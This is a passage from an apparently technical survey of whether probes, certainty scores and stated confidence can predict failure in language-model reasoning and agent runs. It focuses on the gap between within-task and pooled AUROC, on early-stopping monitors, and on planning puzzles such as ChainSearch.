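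The gap ranked a right response above a wrong one in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the different-question figure, because 99% of pairs came from different questions. Weighting every question equally, instead of every pair, raises the same-question figure to 61.5%. That figure varies by model, from 53% for GPT-OSS-20B to 67% for Qwen3 8B. Two other common measures of certainty, including one based on entropy, averaged only 53%.

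Part of the contrast comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. These are easy to rank against other questions, and they never enter a same-question comparison. Zhou and colleagues measured how well the average gap for each question ranked questions by the model's success rate, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale as AUROC. The score was 0.740 on all questions and 0.666 on those the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The remaining advantage over the same-question score of 0.615 is small enough to be due to chance. Certainty may therefore be only slightly better at ranking these questions by success rate than at ranking the answers to one of them.

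Information about a question's difficulty appears earlier in a response than information about whether the response is right. The first 1,000 or so tokens are nearly as useful as longer stretches for ranking questions by difficulty, but short openings are close to chance at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. That separation improves towards the end, and the final answer's own tokens have a same-question AUROC of 0.633. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also found their best predictions near the answer, but most of their AUROCs could not rule out difficulty as the cause. The same-question AUROC holds difficulty constant because it compares pairs of responses to the same question.

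Kirin's logic task is the main case where an early signal still separates right from wrong attempts at the same question. As described earlier, a probe on the first 48 tokens ranked the right attempt above the wrong one in 74% of pairs. Much of this seems to come from wrong attempts reaching an answer too quickly. In 237 pairs scored by probes trained on other questions, the wrong attempt stated its answer sooner than the right one 78% of the time, though nearly always after the tokens the probe read. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. On GSM8K, where haste hardly separated right attempts from wrong ones, it ranked 53% of pairs correctly, and on a sibling model 57%. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. The short failures in the 7-billion-parameter model also suggest that early signals detect rushing.

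### Three ways to get a problem wrong

When a model gets a problem wrong, the problem may be beyond its ability, or another attempt might have succeeded. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sorted failures by restarting the model 8 or 16 times from each of several points along a wrong solution and counting how often it then got the right answer. If the success rate never exceeded 10%, even when the model restarted from the bare problem, they classed the failure as a capability gap. If restarts worked at every point, they called it a near miss. The third kind of failure starts out recoverable but becomes unrecoverable at one step, for example when the model makes a sign error in a sound derivation and builds on it.

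Capability gaps were the most common type of failure for both Qwen3 4B and 8B on hard mathematics. A probe trained in the usual way, on whether the final answer was right, had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.77 or 0.78 for a classifier that used only eleven features of the text. At the end of the 8B model's wrong solutions, the probe gave a probability of success of at least 50% to 81% of the solutions lost at one step and 47% of the near misses. The share for capability gaps was within two points of 81%.

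This probe gives its lowest scores to near misses, the failures that a retry can fix, whereas a probe that measured only difficulty would give them to problems the model can't solve. Perhaps this probe responds to how settled a solution looks, since a model can pursue a hopeless approach smoothly. But the pattern depends on how the probe is trained. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states using the restart success rates. The first probe gave a solution lost at one step a higher score than a near miss in 76% of pairs, and the second did so in 40%. The hidden states evidently support either ordering, so an operator can't tell from calibration on final answers which failures will trigger an alarm.

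Finding the faulty step is harder still. Faulty steps tend to come late, so a simple rule can use the solution's length to guess a late step. In ten training runs on the 4B model, a probe trained to find the faulty step never beat that rule, although averaging several probes did beat it in one version of the test. The researchers tested only one pair of layers, so other layers may hold more information about where the error is.

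### Stopping doomed runs

Early warning is most useful for agents, because a failing run can use a lot of computation before anyone sees the result. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents in two simulated environments. In TextCraft, an agent works through recipes to craft an item, and in WebShop, it searches a shop for a product that fits a description. Three models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, each produced 800 runs per environment. After each round (one action and the environment's response), a linear probe used the hidden state at the action's last token to predict whether the run would fail.

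For Qwen 2.5 7B on TextCraft, the probe's AUROC was already 0.86 in round 1. For Qwen3 1.7B on WebShop, it rose from 0.591 in round 1 to 0.896 in round 3.

To turn the probe into a stopping rule, Ruan and colleagues placed a check after each of the first six rounds. A run stops if its failure score is above that round's threshold. Successful runs have to pass every check, so the losses can add up. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, together they pass between 96% and 98%, depending on whether they stop the same runs. The researchers therefore chose the six thresholds jointly, to save as many tokens as possible while letting 90% of successful runs pass all six checks. The best savings were 60.2% of generated tokens on TextCraft and 54.9% on WebShop. When 95% of successful runs had to pass, the best savings were 45.0% and 41.5%. On WebShop with Qwen3 1.7B, a monitor that used only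 behaviour, such as error messages and token probabilities, saved about 10%, compared with 42% for the probe.

The reported AUROCs don't show whether these probes recognise bad runs or hard tasks, because they pool runs from different tasks. Comparing runs of the same task could answer this, since each TextCraft task had eight runs and each WebShop task four. The researchers kept training and test tasks separate, which stops a probe from memorising tasks but not from learning what hard tasks look like. The rise in AUROC between rounds hints that the probes detect something about the run, because a score based only on the task description would be unlikely to improve. But search results can also reveal that a product is hard to find, and each AUROC covers only the runs still going, which are a different group each round.

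### Repeated runs of coding agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made the missing comparison on other data. They gathered public collections of agents' repeated attempts at the same tasks, mostly requests to fix bugs in real software. In their main collections, at most about 0.07% of all pairs were same-task pairs.

The largest collection has 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models. The predictors for these runs use only visible behaviour, such as message lengths, errors, repetition and wording. The table compares them with a score equal to the same model's failure rate on the same task.

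| What the score uses | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty only | 80,036 | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The score that ignores the run is by far the best on the pooled measure. Within tasks, the predictors start near chance and improve with more turns. Runs that end early drop out of the later rows, and this alone could produce the rise, so the researchers followed only the runs that lasted at least ten turns. Among these, the within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to about 0.60 after ten.

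In a second collection, of 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.67. The strength of the model may explain the difference from the first collection. In a third collection, with 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Weak agents may fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work. If this trend holds, results from small models will overstate how well monitors work on current ones.

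Monitors built by other teams did no better early on. One released system had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC could only be 0.5 at that point, and within five steps it was still between 0.45 and 0.52. Setting a checkpoint at a fraction of the run, such as a quarter, also inflates scores, because that point can't be located until the run ends and so reveals the run's final length. One monitor scored 0.63 at such a checkpoint and 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

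Hidden states might still contain information that behaviour doesn't show. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used runs from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), in which two open models attempted each of 500 bug-fixing tasks ten times. They trained probes to predict a run's final outcome from hidden states at four layers after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, and tested them on tasks not used in training. At distinguishing between attempts at the same task, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.509 for Qwen3.6 35B and 0.513 for Laguna XS.2, where 0.5 is chance. Only one combination of layer and turn, with an AUROC of 0.551 on Qwen, was statistically distinguishable from chance.

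The method could detect a signal, since a planted feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.0. The hidden states also identified the agent's software project almost perfectly and indicated how long the run had lasted. On Laguna, three simple measures of length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every turn but were at chance within tasks. That test covered 142 tasks with both successful and failed runs and left out runs longer than 16,000 tokens. It was large enough to rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but could not rule out 0.53. A signal could also appear later in the run, since behaviour over complete runs in the same collection reached 0.656.

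Silva and colleagues report better results than these, with AUROCs of up to 0.83, but their probes predicted whether the current code passed its tests, not whether the run would eventually succeed. An agent whose code fails at turn 10 may repair it by turn 40, so a probe can be accurate about the current code and still predict the run's outcome poorly. For Laguna on the harder of two benchmarks, the AUROC was about 0.82 for the current code, 0.65 for the code 25 steps later and 0.60 for the code 50 steps later. Task difficulty is the same however far ahead a probe predicts, so it could explain the accuracy that remains at every distance but probably not the decline. Some of the higher AUROC for the current code may come from information about how far the run has progressed. Silva and colleagues give no within-task figures.

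The conflict with Ruan and colleagues' results is harder to settle. Their models are small, and failing runs stand out most in small models. Their tasks are also much shorter than software repair tasks, so round 3 may be close to the end of an attempt. Recomputing their AUROCs within each task would show how much of the 0.896 remains.

### What a signal is good for

Recognising hard tasks is enough if an operator only has to decide how many attempts to give each task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the benefit by replaying recorded runs under fixed token budgets. With two million tokens and Qwen3.6 35B, a policy that favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token solved 162 of the 500 tasks. Going through the tasks in turn solved 53, and a policy given every success rate in advance solved 173. The estimate-based policy had access to the number of tokens used in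 past runs on each task, which an operator would not have for new tasks.

Zhou and colleagues used early certainty to set the number of responses per question, stopping once 32 responses had begun confidently or 256 had been generated in total. They then used certainty over the last 500 tokens to weight the votes for the final answer. Compared with a plain majority vote over 256 responses, this cut generated tokens by 82.4% and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%. Nearly all the reduction in tokens came from using early certainty as a signal of difficulty. The weighting, which has to distinguish between responses to the same question, added 1.1 percentage points to accuracy, with gains in four of the five models.

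Stopping a run needs a strong within-task signal. In the replays, a monitor that acts after five turns helped the allocation policy solve more tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. The early monitors in the study reached 0.50 to 0.55. These thresholds come from one model and one set of tasks. For Qwen3-Coder, even a perfect monitor gave no benefit until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

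The requirement is strict partly because a good allocation policy already directs tokens to tasks that usually succeed. Suppose a task succeeds 80% of the time, and a monitor stops half of the failing runs and a tenth of the successful ones. Its within-task AUROC is 0.70, far better than any of the early monitors, yet in a hundred runs it stops 8 successes along with 10 failures.

A monitor can still save tokens if it waits before judging a run. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to read an agent's recent steps. Part of the training compared successful and failed runs of the same task at similar points in their progress, which pushes the monitor to learn how the run is going rather than how hard the task is. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. With thresholds set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved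 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models. The largest saving was on Qwen3.6 27B, where a rule that looked only at the number of steps saved 11.4%. The paper gives no within-task AUROC, so it remains uncertain why the monitor did better than the step count.

Retrying after an alarm tests more directly whether the alarm found a bad run. Wang and colleagues set the monitor to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, and restarted every stopped run from scratch. Out of every 100 runs of Qwen3.6 27B, the monitor stopped about 23 that would have failed and 16 that would have succeeded. After restarting, 20.2% of the first group (4.6 runs) succeeded and 27.5% of the second (4.4 runs) failed, so the overall success rate rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could also inspect and reuse the stopped run's code changes, 28.9% of the first group succeeded and only 8.8%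 of the second failed, which raised the overall rate to 71.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the earlier work, since restarting from scratch after the same alarms barely improved the success rate.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, explain why an accurate alarm can still trigger the wrong action. In the two-problem example, 8 of the 10 failures are on the hard problem. A score based only on difficulty flags those 8, but a retry there succeeds 20% of the time. It misses the 2 failures on the easy problem, where a retry would succeed 80% of the time.

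Their main data are 3,492 runs in which seven recent models each attempted 500 bug-fixing tasks once. They compared predictors that read the first 20 steps of a run with two scores that ignore the run: the share of 16 other models that failed the task, and the overall failure rate of the model that made the run. The other models' failure rate on the task had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while the predictors had 0.62 or 0.63. When different models attempted the same task, the model's overall failure rate had an AUROC of 0.72, and the predictors had 0.60 or 0.61. When the weaker model succeeded and the stronger one failed, the predictors rated the weaker model's run as more likely to fail more than half the time, so they had partly learned to recognise weak models. Adding the predictors to the two simple scores changed the pooled AUROC by an amount equivalent to zero.

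Each model attempted each task only once, so these results don't show whether the predictors could distinguish between two runs of the same model on the same task. To study repeated attempts, Shi and Assunção used older runs by two Llama models on 522 tasks. Task difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and chance differences between runs accounted for 42%. Retrying could therefore fix many failures, if a monitor could identify them. Only 4.6% of the variation came from one model being better suited to a particular task, which an operator would need to know to choose a model for each task. Choosing whichever model had done better on a task in earlier runs gained 0.09 percentage points over always using the model that was better overall.

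### Probes trained on facts

None of these experiments tests a signal learned from facts. The probes and monitors were trained on the outcomes of solutions or runs, and certainty needs no training. Cencerrado and colleagues learned a direction from trivia, but they applied it only at the end of the question, so it couldn't distinguish between attempts at the same question.

The entity probe of Obeso and colleagues runs on the solution itself, so its AUROC could in principle exceed 0.5 within a problem. The matched-pair test proposed earlier could use the 128 MATH problems that have 256 public solutions each, so nobody would have to generate new ones. Researchers could run Llama 3.1 8B and its existing entity probe on these solutions, although another model wrote them. If the probe detects the results of checking, its within-problem AUROC should be near 0.5 in the opening tokens and rise once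 a solution contains something to check.

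## Can a model tell that its plan has gone wrong?

A plan can fail even when no single step in it is wrong, as in the earlier flight-booking example. Suppose a player has to make 32 from the numbers 2, 3 and 10, using each at most once. The player can multiply 3 by 10 and then add 2. Adding 2 and 3 first is also legal, and the sum is correct, but it leaves 5 and 10, and no operation on those gives 32. A signal that detects missing facts or false statements would not catch this mistake, because the move involves neither. Catching it requires information about whether the goal can still be reached.

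Language models often write plans with hidden mistakes. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models plan 100 recipes and ran the plans in a simulated kitchen that tracks details such as contamination. Some mistakes were silent failures, which produce no error message, such as cutting raw chicken and then salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Between 29% and 56% of each model's plans contained silent failures, and 20% to 45% contained one that no later step could undo, as with the contaminated salad. When Lu and colleagues gave each model its draft back with a checklist of things to look for, the share of plans with silent failures fell from 56% to 14% for GPT-5.4, but only from 52% to 46% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some models can evidently find such flaws when a prompt tells them what kinds to look for, which is easier than noticing them unprompted.

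Agents also miss signs that a task was impossible from the start. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes requests involving products or code repositories that don't exist, and reports that agents frequently ignore the signs of this, although they could point out the problem. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), which also scores whether agents recognise unachievable goals, finds little evidence that prompting strategies or agent designs give models planning competence. But a model's hidden states might contain information about an unworkable plan that its behaviour doesn't show.

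### A number puzzle with dead ends

In October 2026, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for such information in a puzzle called ChainSearch. The solver gets six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. Each move replaces two numbers with their sum, difference, product or quotient, which must be a positive whole number, and the solver need not use all six. The solver writes out every move, and can write BACK to return to an earlier state. One of the training examples starts with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and has a target of 425:

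| Step | What the solver does | Numbers it then has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450 | 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 |
| 2 | writes BACK | the original six |
| 3 | multiplies 10 by 50 to get 500 | 3, 6, 10, 75 and 500 |
| 4 | subtracts 75 from 500 to get 425 | 3, 6, 10 and 425 |

The trace then records success and ends with the answer, (10 × 50) − 75.

A state counts as reachable if a series of legal forward moves, without BACK, leads from it to the target. A computer can check this exactly by searching through the moves. Because the label depends only on the numbers, it doesn't show whether the solver will succeed. The solver may fail from a reachable state, or back out of a dead end and succeed. The researchers therefore added a second label for whether the final answer was correct.

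The target can still be reached after 6 × 75, though the paper presents that state as a dead end: 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. This hardly matters if the error is only in the illustration. If the labelling program makes the same mistake, some of the reachability labels are also wrong, though the labels for final success are not.

The model has 3 million parameters and four layers. Nwadike and colleagues trained it from scratch, first on about 7 million random sequences of moves and then on about 800,000 solutions written by a search program. The trained model solved 71% of new puzzles. The search program follows rules of thumb and sometimes abandons a state it could have solved. In one trace, it has the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 141 and needs to make 135, but it writes BACK even though 141 − (2 × 3) = 135. BACK in the training data therefore means only that the program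 gave up on a branch, so the data did not directly train the model to recognise dead ends.

Probes on the model's own traces could predict final success. The 16,114 test traces had targets that did not occur in the probes' training data. AUROC was above chance early in the trace, dipped slightly, then rose to about 0.94 by the end. The curve looked much the same in every part of the model and when the researchers left out traces with more than eight BACKs. They conclude that the hidden states also reveal reachability, but they plot AUROC only for final success.

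The 0.94 is less impressive than it looks because the model has written its answer by the end of a trace, so a probe there can respond to the finished solution. The earlier values pool puzzles of varying difficulty, and the paper reports no baseline from visible features, such as how close the available numbers are to the target. The signals for reachability and final success also differ. Even in the attention heads, where the two agreed best, directions computed from averages had a cosine of only about 0.5.

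### Steering did not improve the search

Nwadike and colleagues then tested whether these directions could make the model reason better. They used three kinds of direction: the weights of a probe, the difference between the average hidden states for correct and incorrect traces, and a vector trained directly to make correct final answers more probable. They added each one at various points in the model and the trace, chose the steering strengths using separate puzzles, and compared the model's performance on 256 or 512 test puzzles with and without steering.

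No direction helped consistently. In the main test on attention heads, none improved more than 5 of the 256 puzzles. The difference of averages improved 5 and worsened 4, the directly trained vector improved 5 and worsened 3, and the probe's weights, applied to all 22 heads, improved 3 and worsened 7. Reversing a direction was no worse than using it as intended, and steering at many points in a trace mostly turned right answers into wrong ones. The directly trained vector's net gain was 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.4 to +2.9. This rules out a large benefit in that setting, but not a gain of a point or two.

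By contrast, steering along entity features does change how often a model refuses, at least at unnaturally high strengths. This difference may arise because refusing is the same behaviour whatever the question, while the right move differs from puzzle to puzzle. The puzzle above requires 10 × 50, but another training example, with a target of 248, requires 10 + 75, and a vector that is the same for every puzzle can't specify both. At most it could change a general tendency, such as how readily the model backs out of a branch. Steering did change how often the model wrote BACK, but without consistently improving its results.

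### From a tiny model to large ones

The small model made a thorough search possible, and because the researchers controlled all its training data, memorised answers cannot explain the results. The results are a clear example of information that a probe can read but steering cannot use. They don't show that large models lack a useful steering direction. This model learned only to continue search traces. Chat training seems to link unknown names to refusals, but nothing in this model's training linked signs of failure to a response. Much larger models also get training that rewards correct answers, which could lead them to use such information.

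The limited evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) covers nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A probe detected wrong reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, but four interventions failed to correct the errors. Copying hidden states from correct solutions into wrong ones made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero. However, Nwadike and colleagues cite work in which steering how often a model reflects or changes its approach improved its answers. So steering can improve reasoning by changing these behaviors, without using a direction that represents correctness.

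Subhnil and colleagues restarted models from points along wrong mathematical solutions, which gives a rough counterpart to reachability in ordinary models. Their measure depends on the model, because a correct solution may still be possible from a point where that model never finds one. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a probe trained on final answers gave lower scores at the step where the model lost the ability to recover than at similarly positioned steps in the same solution. Problem difficulty can't explain this difference, because the steps come from the same problem. They found no clear difference in the 4-billion-parameter model, where they had about a tenth as many cases.

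An average drop like this may not show at which step a particular solution was lost. The study's closest equivalent to a reachability probe was trained on the recovery rates, and in all five training runs it found the lost step less accurately than a rule based on the solution's length. No probe could find that step perfectly, because a solution counts as lost only if the model doesn't recover later, and that partly depends on text it hasn't written yet.

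### Two planning abilities

A study from July 2026 covers more kinds of planning question. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of formally defined problems, such as moving packages by truck and plane. It has eight tasks with 130 questions each. Some concern a single step: which actions are possible now, what an action would change, or where a given plan first breaks down. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as which facts could ever become true, which actions could ever become possible, and what every successful plan must pass through. (The remaining two ask for a useful next action and for unnecessary steps in a plan.)

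The models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families and had between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. They answered directly, after written reasoning, or as agents that could keep notes in files. Huang and colleagues then compared statistical models of the results. The best one gives each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂, and sets the chance of a right answer at

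σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose a language model's first ability exceeds the difficulty by 2 and its second falls short by 2. The two factors are 0.88 and 0.12, which multiply to give about a 10% chance of a correct answer. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, the differences would cancel and the chance would be 50%.

Questions about single steps mostly depended on one ability, and questions about reachability and necessary stages mostly depended on another. Larger language models were much better at the single-step ability but hardly better at the other, and written reasoning helped only the single-step ability. The statistical model with two abilities predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, slightly more than the 84.7% predicted with a single scale. The language models also scored close to zero on action reachability, so any improvement there is hard to detect.

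The researchers also gave Qwen3.5 models candidate answers and trained a probe to tell from their hidden states whether each candidate was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time and the models' own judgements 50% of the time. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model's output wrong, which Huang and colleagues describe as a failure to express what the model represents internally. Their figures imply the full breakdown:

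| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

These are almost exactly the numbers we would expect if the probe's judgments and the models' outputs were unrelated. If the models had tossed a coin each time, the probe would have been right and the output wrong in 33% of cases. So the 32% adds little to the fact that the probe did better, and it does not identify particular questions on which a model had the answer but failed to give it.

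The results by task say more:

| Task | Probe accuracy | Probe right, output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What would this action change? | 0.88 | 45.0% |
| Which facts could ever become true? | 0.71 | 25.2% |
| What must every successful plan pass through? | about 0.58 | 30.2% |
| Which actions could ever become possible? | about 0.58 | 29.7% |

The immediate effects of an action are easy to read from the hidden states, but what is reachable over many steps is much harder. The probe's advantage may depend on how the researchers questioned the models. On yes/no questions with written reasoning, models got 77% right on reachable facts and 78% on necessary stages, both above the probe's accuracy. This comparison is rough because the averages cover different models and conditions, but it suggests that letting a model reason can reveal more than a probe finds.

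Another experiment gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model the missing information. On questions about reachable facts, the model scored 55% without help and 70% with a complete list of what was reachable. With a list of about half, it scored only 37%, presumably because it treated everything missing from the list as impossible. A list altered to support the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 23 points. The model evidently relied on the lists without detecting that they were incomplete or wrong. The complete list made little or no difference on the other two tasks about reachability, so lack of information isn't the whole problem. The probe also didn't predict where the list would help. The list corrected 12% of the wrong answers where the probe had been right and 14% of those where the probe had also been wrong.

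In one failed run, the agent wrote down a doubt, but the doubt did not affect its answer. The agent had to name an action that could never become possible, such as unloading a plane at a place with no airport. It wrongly assumed that the plane's current location was the only airport. It wrote a note to check for others but never did, and it answered with a flight that the plane could have made immediately.

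### A plan is not the same as doubt about it

Hidden states can contain a plan, or the situation it leads to, without any sign that the plan is bad. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains probes on the hidden state at the end of a line of verse to predict the word that will complete the coming rhyme. That word is the content of a plan, and a model can choose it whether or not it suits the poem. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses probes to read whether an action is valid and which facts hold after it. Those properties describe the state of the world, and the model may represent them wrongly. If it represents a locked door as unlocked, a probe may read "unlocked" with high confidence, and that reading would not reveal the error.

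The same distinction applies to coding agents. Silva and colleagues trained probes on 22,714 runs to detect four properties of the program an agent is editing. On the harder of their two benchmarks, taking the better model for each property, the best AUROCs were 0.78 for whether the program parses, 0.83 for whether it passes all its tests, 0.84 for whether it fails fewer tests than at the start, and 0.79 for whether it breaks tests that used to pass. The probes for passing all tests also worked when trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.78 at the best layers.

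The only baseline is a probe trained on shuffled labels, which scores 0.50. This rules out overfitting, but the probe could still be relying on simpler cues. For one model, a probe on the first layer predicted whether the code parses almost as well as one on the best layer, with the first-layer probe reaching an AUROC of 0.76. The harder benchmark mixes several programming languages, and if some produce more syntax errors than others, a probe could do well by recognising the language.

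They also trained probes to predict the state of the code many steps later. On the easier benchmark, the AUROC for predicting whether the code passes all tests fell from 0.77 for the current code to about 0.55 for the code 25 steps later and 0.52 at 50 steps. Silva and colleagues interpret the above-chance values as a "latent programming horizon", meaning that the hidden state contains information about edits the agent has yet to make. But half of all runs contain at most two edits, while the median run has 52 steps, and the label stays the same until the next edit. The code 25 steps later is therefore often the same as the current code, so a probe that detects only the current code's state would still score above chance. Scoring the probes only where the label changes between the current and later step, and only among runs of the same task, would show whether the hidden states contain information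 about later edits.

Even if the horizon is real, it need not reflect uncertainty in the agent. An agent may represent the edit it's about to make, and a probe trained on test results may learn that edits of that kind usually fail. The prediction of failure would then come from the probe's training labels, and the agent might have no tendency to reconsider. Silva and colleagues note that their results do not show whether the agents use this information.

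### Finding the step that failed

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models can find where a failed run went wrong by using its transcript. The transcripts come from teams of agents that gave a wrong final answer, and each is labeled with the earliest step that caused the failure. A probe scores the hidden state at the end of every step, and the step with the highest score is its guess. The researchers compared the probe with three ways of asking the model. The table gives the percentage of transcripts for which each method found the exact step.

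| Method | Short transcripts (9 steps on average) | Long transcripts (29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, best of three prompts | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, probe | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| Seven small models, probe | 36.5–47.6 | 17.9–28.6 |
| Five closed models, asked directly | 42.9–52.4 | 25.0–39.3 |

Random guessing would find the right step in roughly one in nine short transcripts, so asking the 7-billion-parameter model does little better than guessing. The probe does far better than that, and about as well as asking much stronger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. But the tests are small. The percentages imply 63 short transcripts and 28 long ones, so the 28.6% and 7.1% represent eight and two successes among the long ones.

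A more serious gap is the lack of a baseline that uses only position, such as the length rule in the Qwen3 tests. If failures tend to start at certain points in a transcript, or with certain agents, a probe can learn that pattern without recognising a mistake. Zheng and colleagues also trained probes at two places in every layer, and they don't say whether they used separate transcripts to choose the best place.

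They did find an intervention that works, called grafting. Some attention heads attend mainly to the failing step, and others contribute most to the step number the model writes. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and adds the direction for the winning step number to the second. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on short transcripts from 14.3% to 30.2%, and it beat the best prompt for all seven models on both sets. The added direction varies by transcript, depending on the vote, while the ChainSearch experiments added the same vector for every puzzle. This fits the idea that a fixed direction fails because the right correction varies. But naming a faulty step is easier than replacing it with a good one, and the models in these tests were judging other agents' work after the fact, not their own plans.

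### The missing test

No published study seems to have taken a probe trained on facts and tested it on planning. The closest work, *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), takes probes trained on benchmark questions and tests them on long factual texts rather than on plans. The planning probes described here were all trained on planning examples, so at best they show that the probing method carries over from facts to planning.

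A small version of the ChainSearch puzzle would make a direct test possible. Llama 3.1 8B is the obvious model, because it already has both an entity probe and a direction fitted to trivia. Researchers would show it puzzles small enough to search completely, each followed by a supplied first move. Some moves would contain false arithmetic, so that truth and reachability vary independently. For the puzzle with 2, 3 and 10 and a target of 32, four such moves are:

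| Supplied move | Is the equation true? | Can the resulting numbers make 32? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 = 30 | yes | yes (30 + 2) |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | yes | no |
| 2 × 10 = 29 | no | yes (29 + 3) |
| 2 + 3 = 6 | no | no |

A signal that reflects checking should score the last two moves higher than the first two, while a signal of reachability should distinguish the second and fourth moves from the others. Comparing moves only within the same puzzle would remove the effect of puzzle difficulty. Retraining a probe on the puzzles would show how much information about reachability it can recover, and a classifier given only the numbers would show how much of that information comes from simple cues, such as the distance to the target.

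A second stage would let the model choose its own moves. Researchers would compare different attempts at the same puzzle, recording whether the fact-trained entity probe scores dead ends higher than reachable states at the same point, and whether the model backs out of the dead ends more often. If the probe mainly detects the results of checking, it should react to an arithmetic error such as 2 + 3 = 6 but miss a correct sum that leads to a dead end, such as 2 + 3 = 5. If it reacts to both, and the classifier given only the numbers can't account for the result, a signal learned from facts carries over to planning.

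## Does stated confidence hold up on mathematics, code and agent tasks?

People who use a closed model can't read its hidden states, so its stated confidence is often their only warning that an answer may be wrong. If uncertainty carries over from facts to reasoning in the model's behaviour, stated confidence that drops on obscure trivia should also drop on derivations, programs and agent runs that will fail.

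### Facts and mathematics on the same models

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compares seven models' stated confidence on factual and mathematical questions. Each model stated its confidence as a percentage before answering, when it was told not to solve the problem, and again after answering. The factual questions come from three trivia-style datasets, and the mathematical questions come from GSM8K, MATH and a set of simpler word problems. The table gives AUROCs, with expected calibration errors in brackets.

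| Model | Facts, before | Facts, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 (0.20) | 0.61 (0.19) | 0.72 (0.38) | 0.75 (0.32) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 (0.07) | 0.70 (0.08) | 0.50 (0.19) | 0.79 (0.11) |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.67 (0.25) | 0.71 (0.22) | 0.66 (0.31) | 0.69 (0.27) |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.64 (0.32) | 0.70 (0.29) | 0.63 (0.32) | 0.65 (0.27) |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.60 (0.47) | 0.64 (0.31) | 0.62 (0.27) | 0.65 (0.22) |
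| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 (0.29) | 0.67 (0.23) | 0.53 (0.34) | 0.57 (0.31) |
| Qwen3 7B | 0.56 (0.32) | 0.60 (0.32) | 0.51 (0.41) | 0.53 (0.37) |

After answering, four of the five open models had confidence that separated right from wrong answers less well on mathematics than on facts, but the two closed models did better on mathematics. Claude's confidence on mathematics predicted correctness no better than guessing before it solved the problem, but had an AUROC of 0.79 afterwards. On facts, its AUROC barely changed. This fits the idea that a model has to produce a derivation before it can check it. GPT-5.4 fits less well, since its AUROC on mathematics was already 0.72 before it solved the problem. AUROCs typically varied by about 0.05 between repetitions, so small differences in the table mean little.

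The calibration errors need more caution, because the test sets are artificial mixtures in which right answers and wrong answers are each capped at 65%. A model that gets 95% of school word problems right and always states 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated in ordinary use, but it will look 30 points overconfident on a set where 65% of its answers are right. The calibration errors on mathematics are therefore probably too high for strong models. The mixing does not distort AUROC in this way, because AUROC does not depend on the proportions of right and wrong answers.

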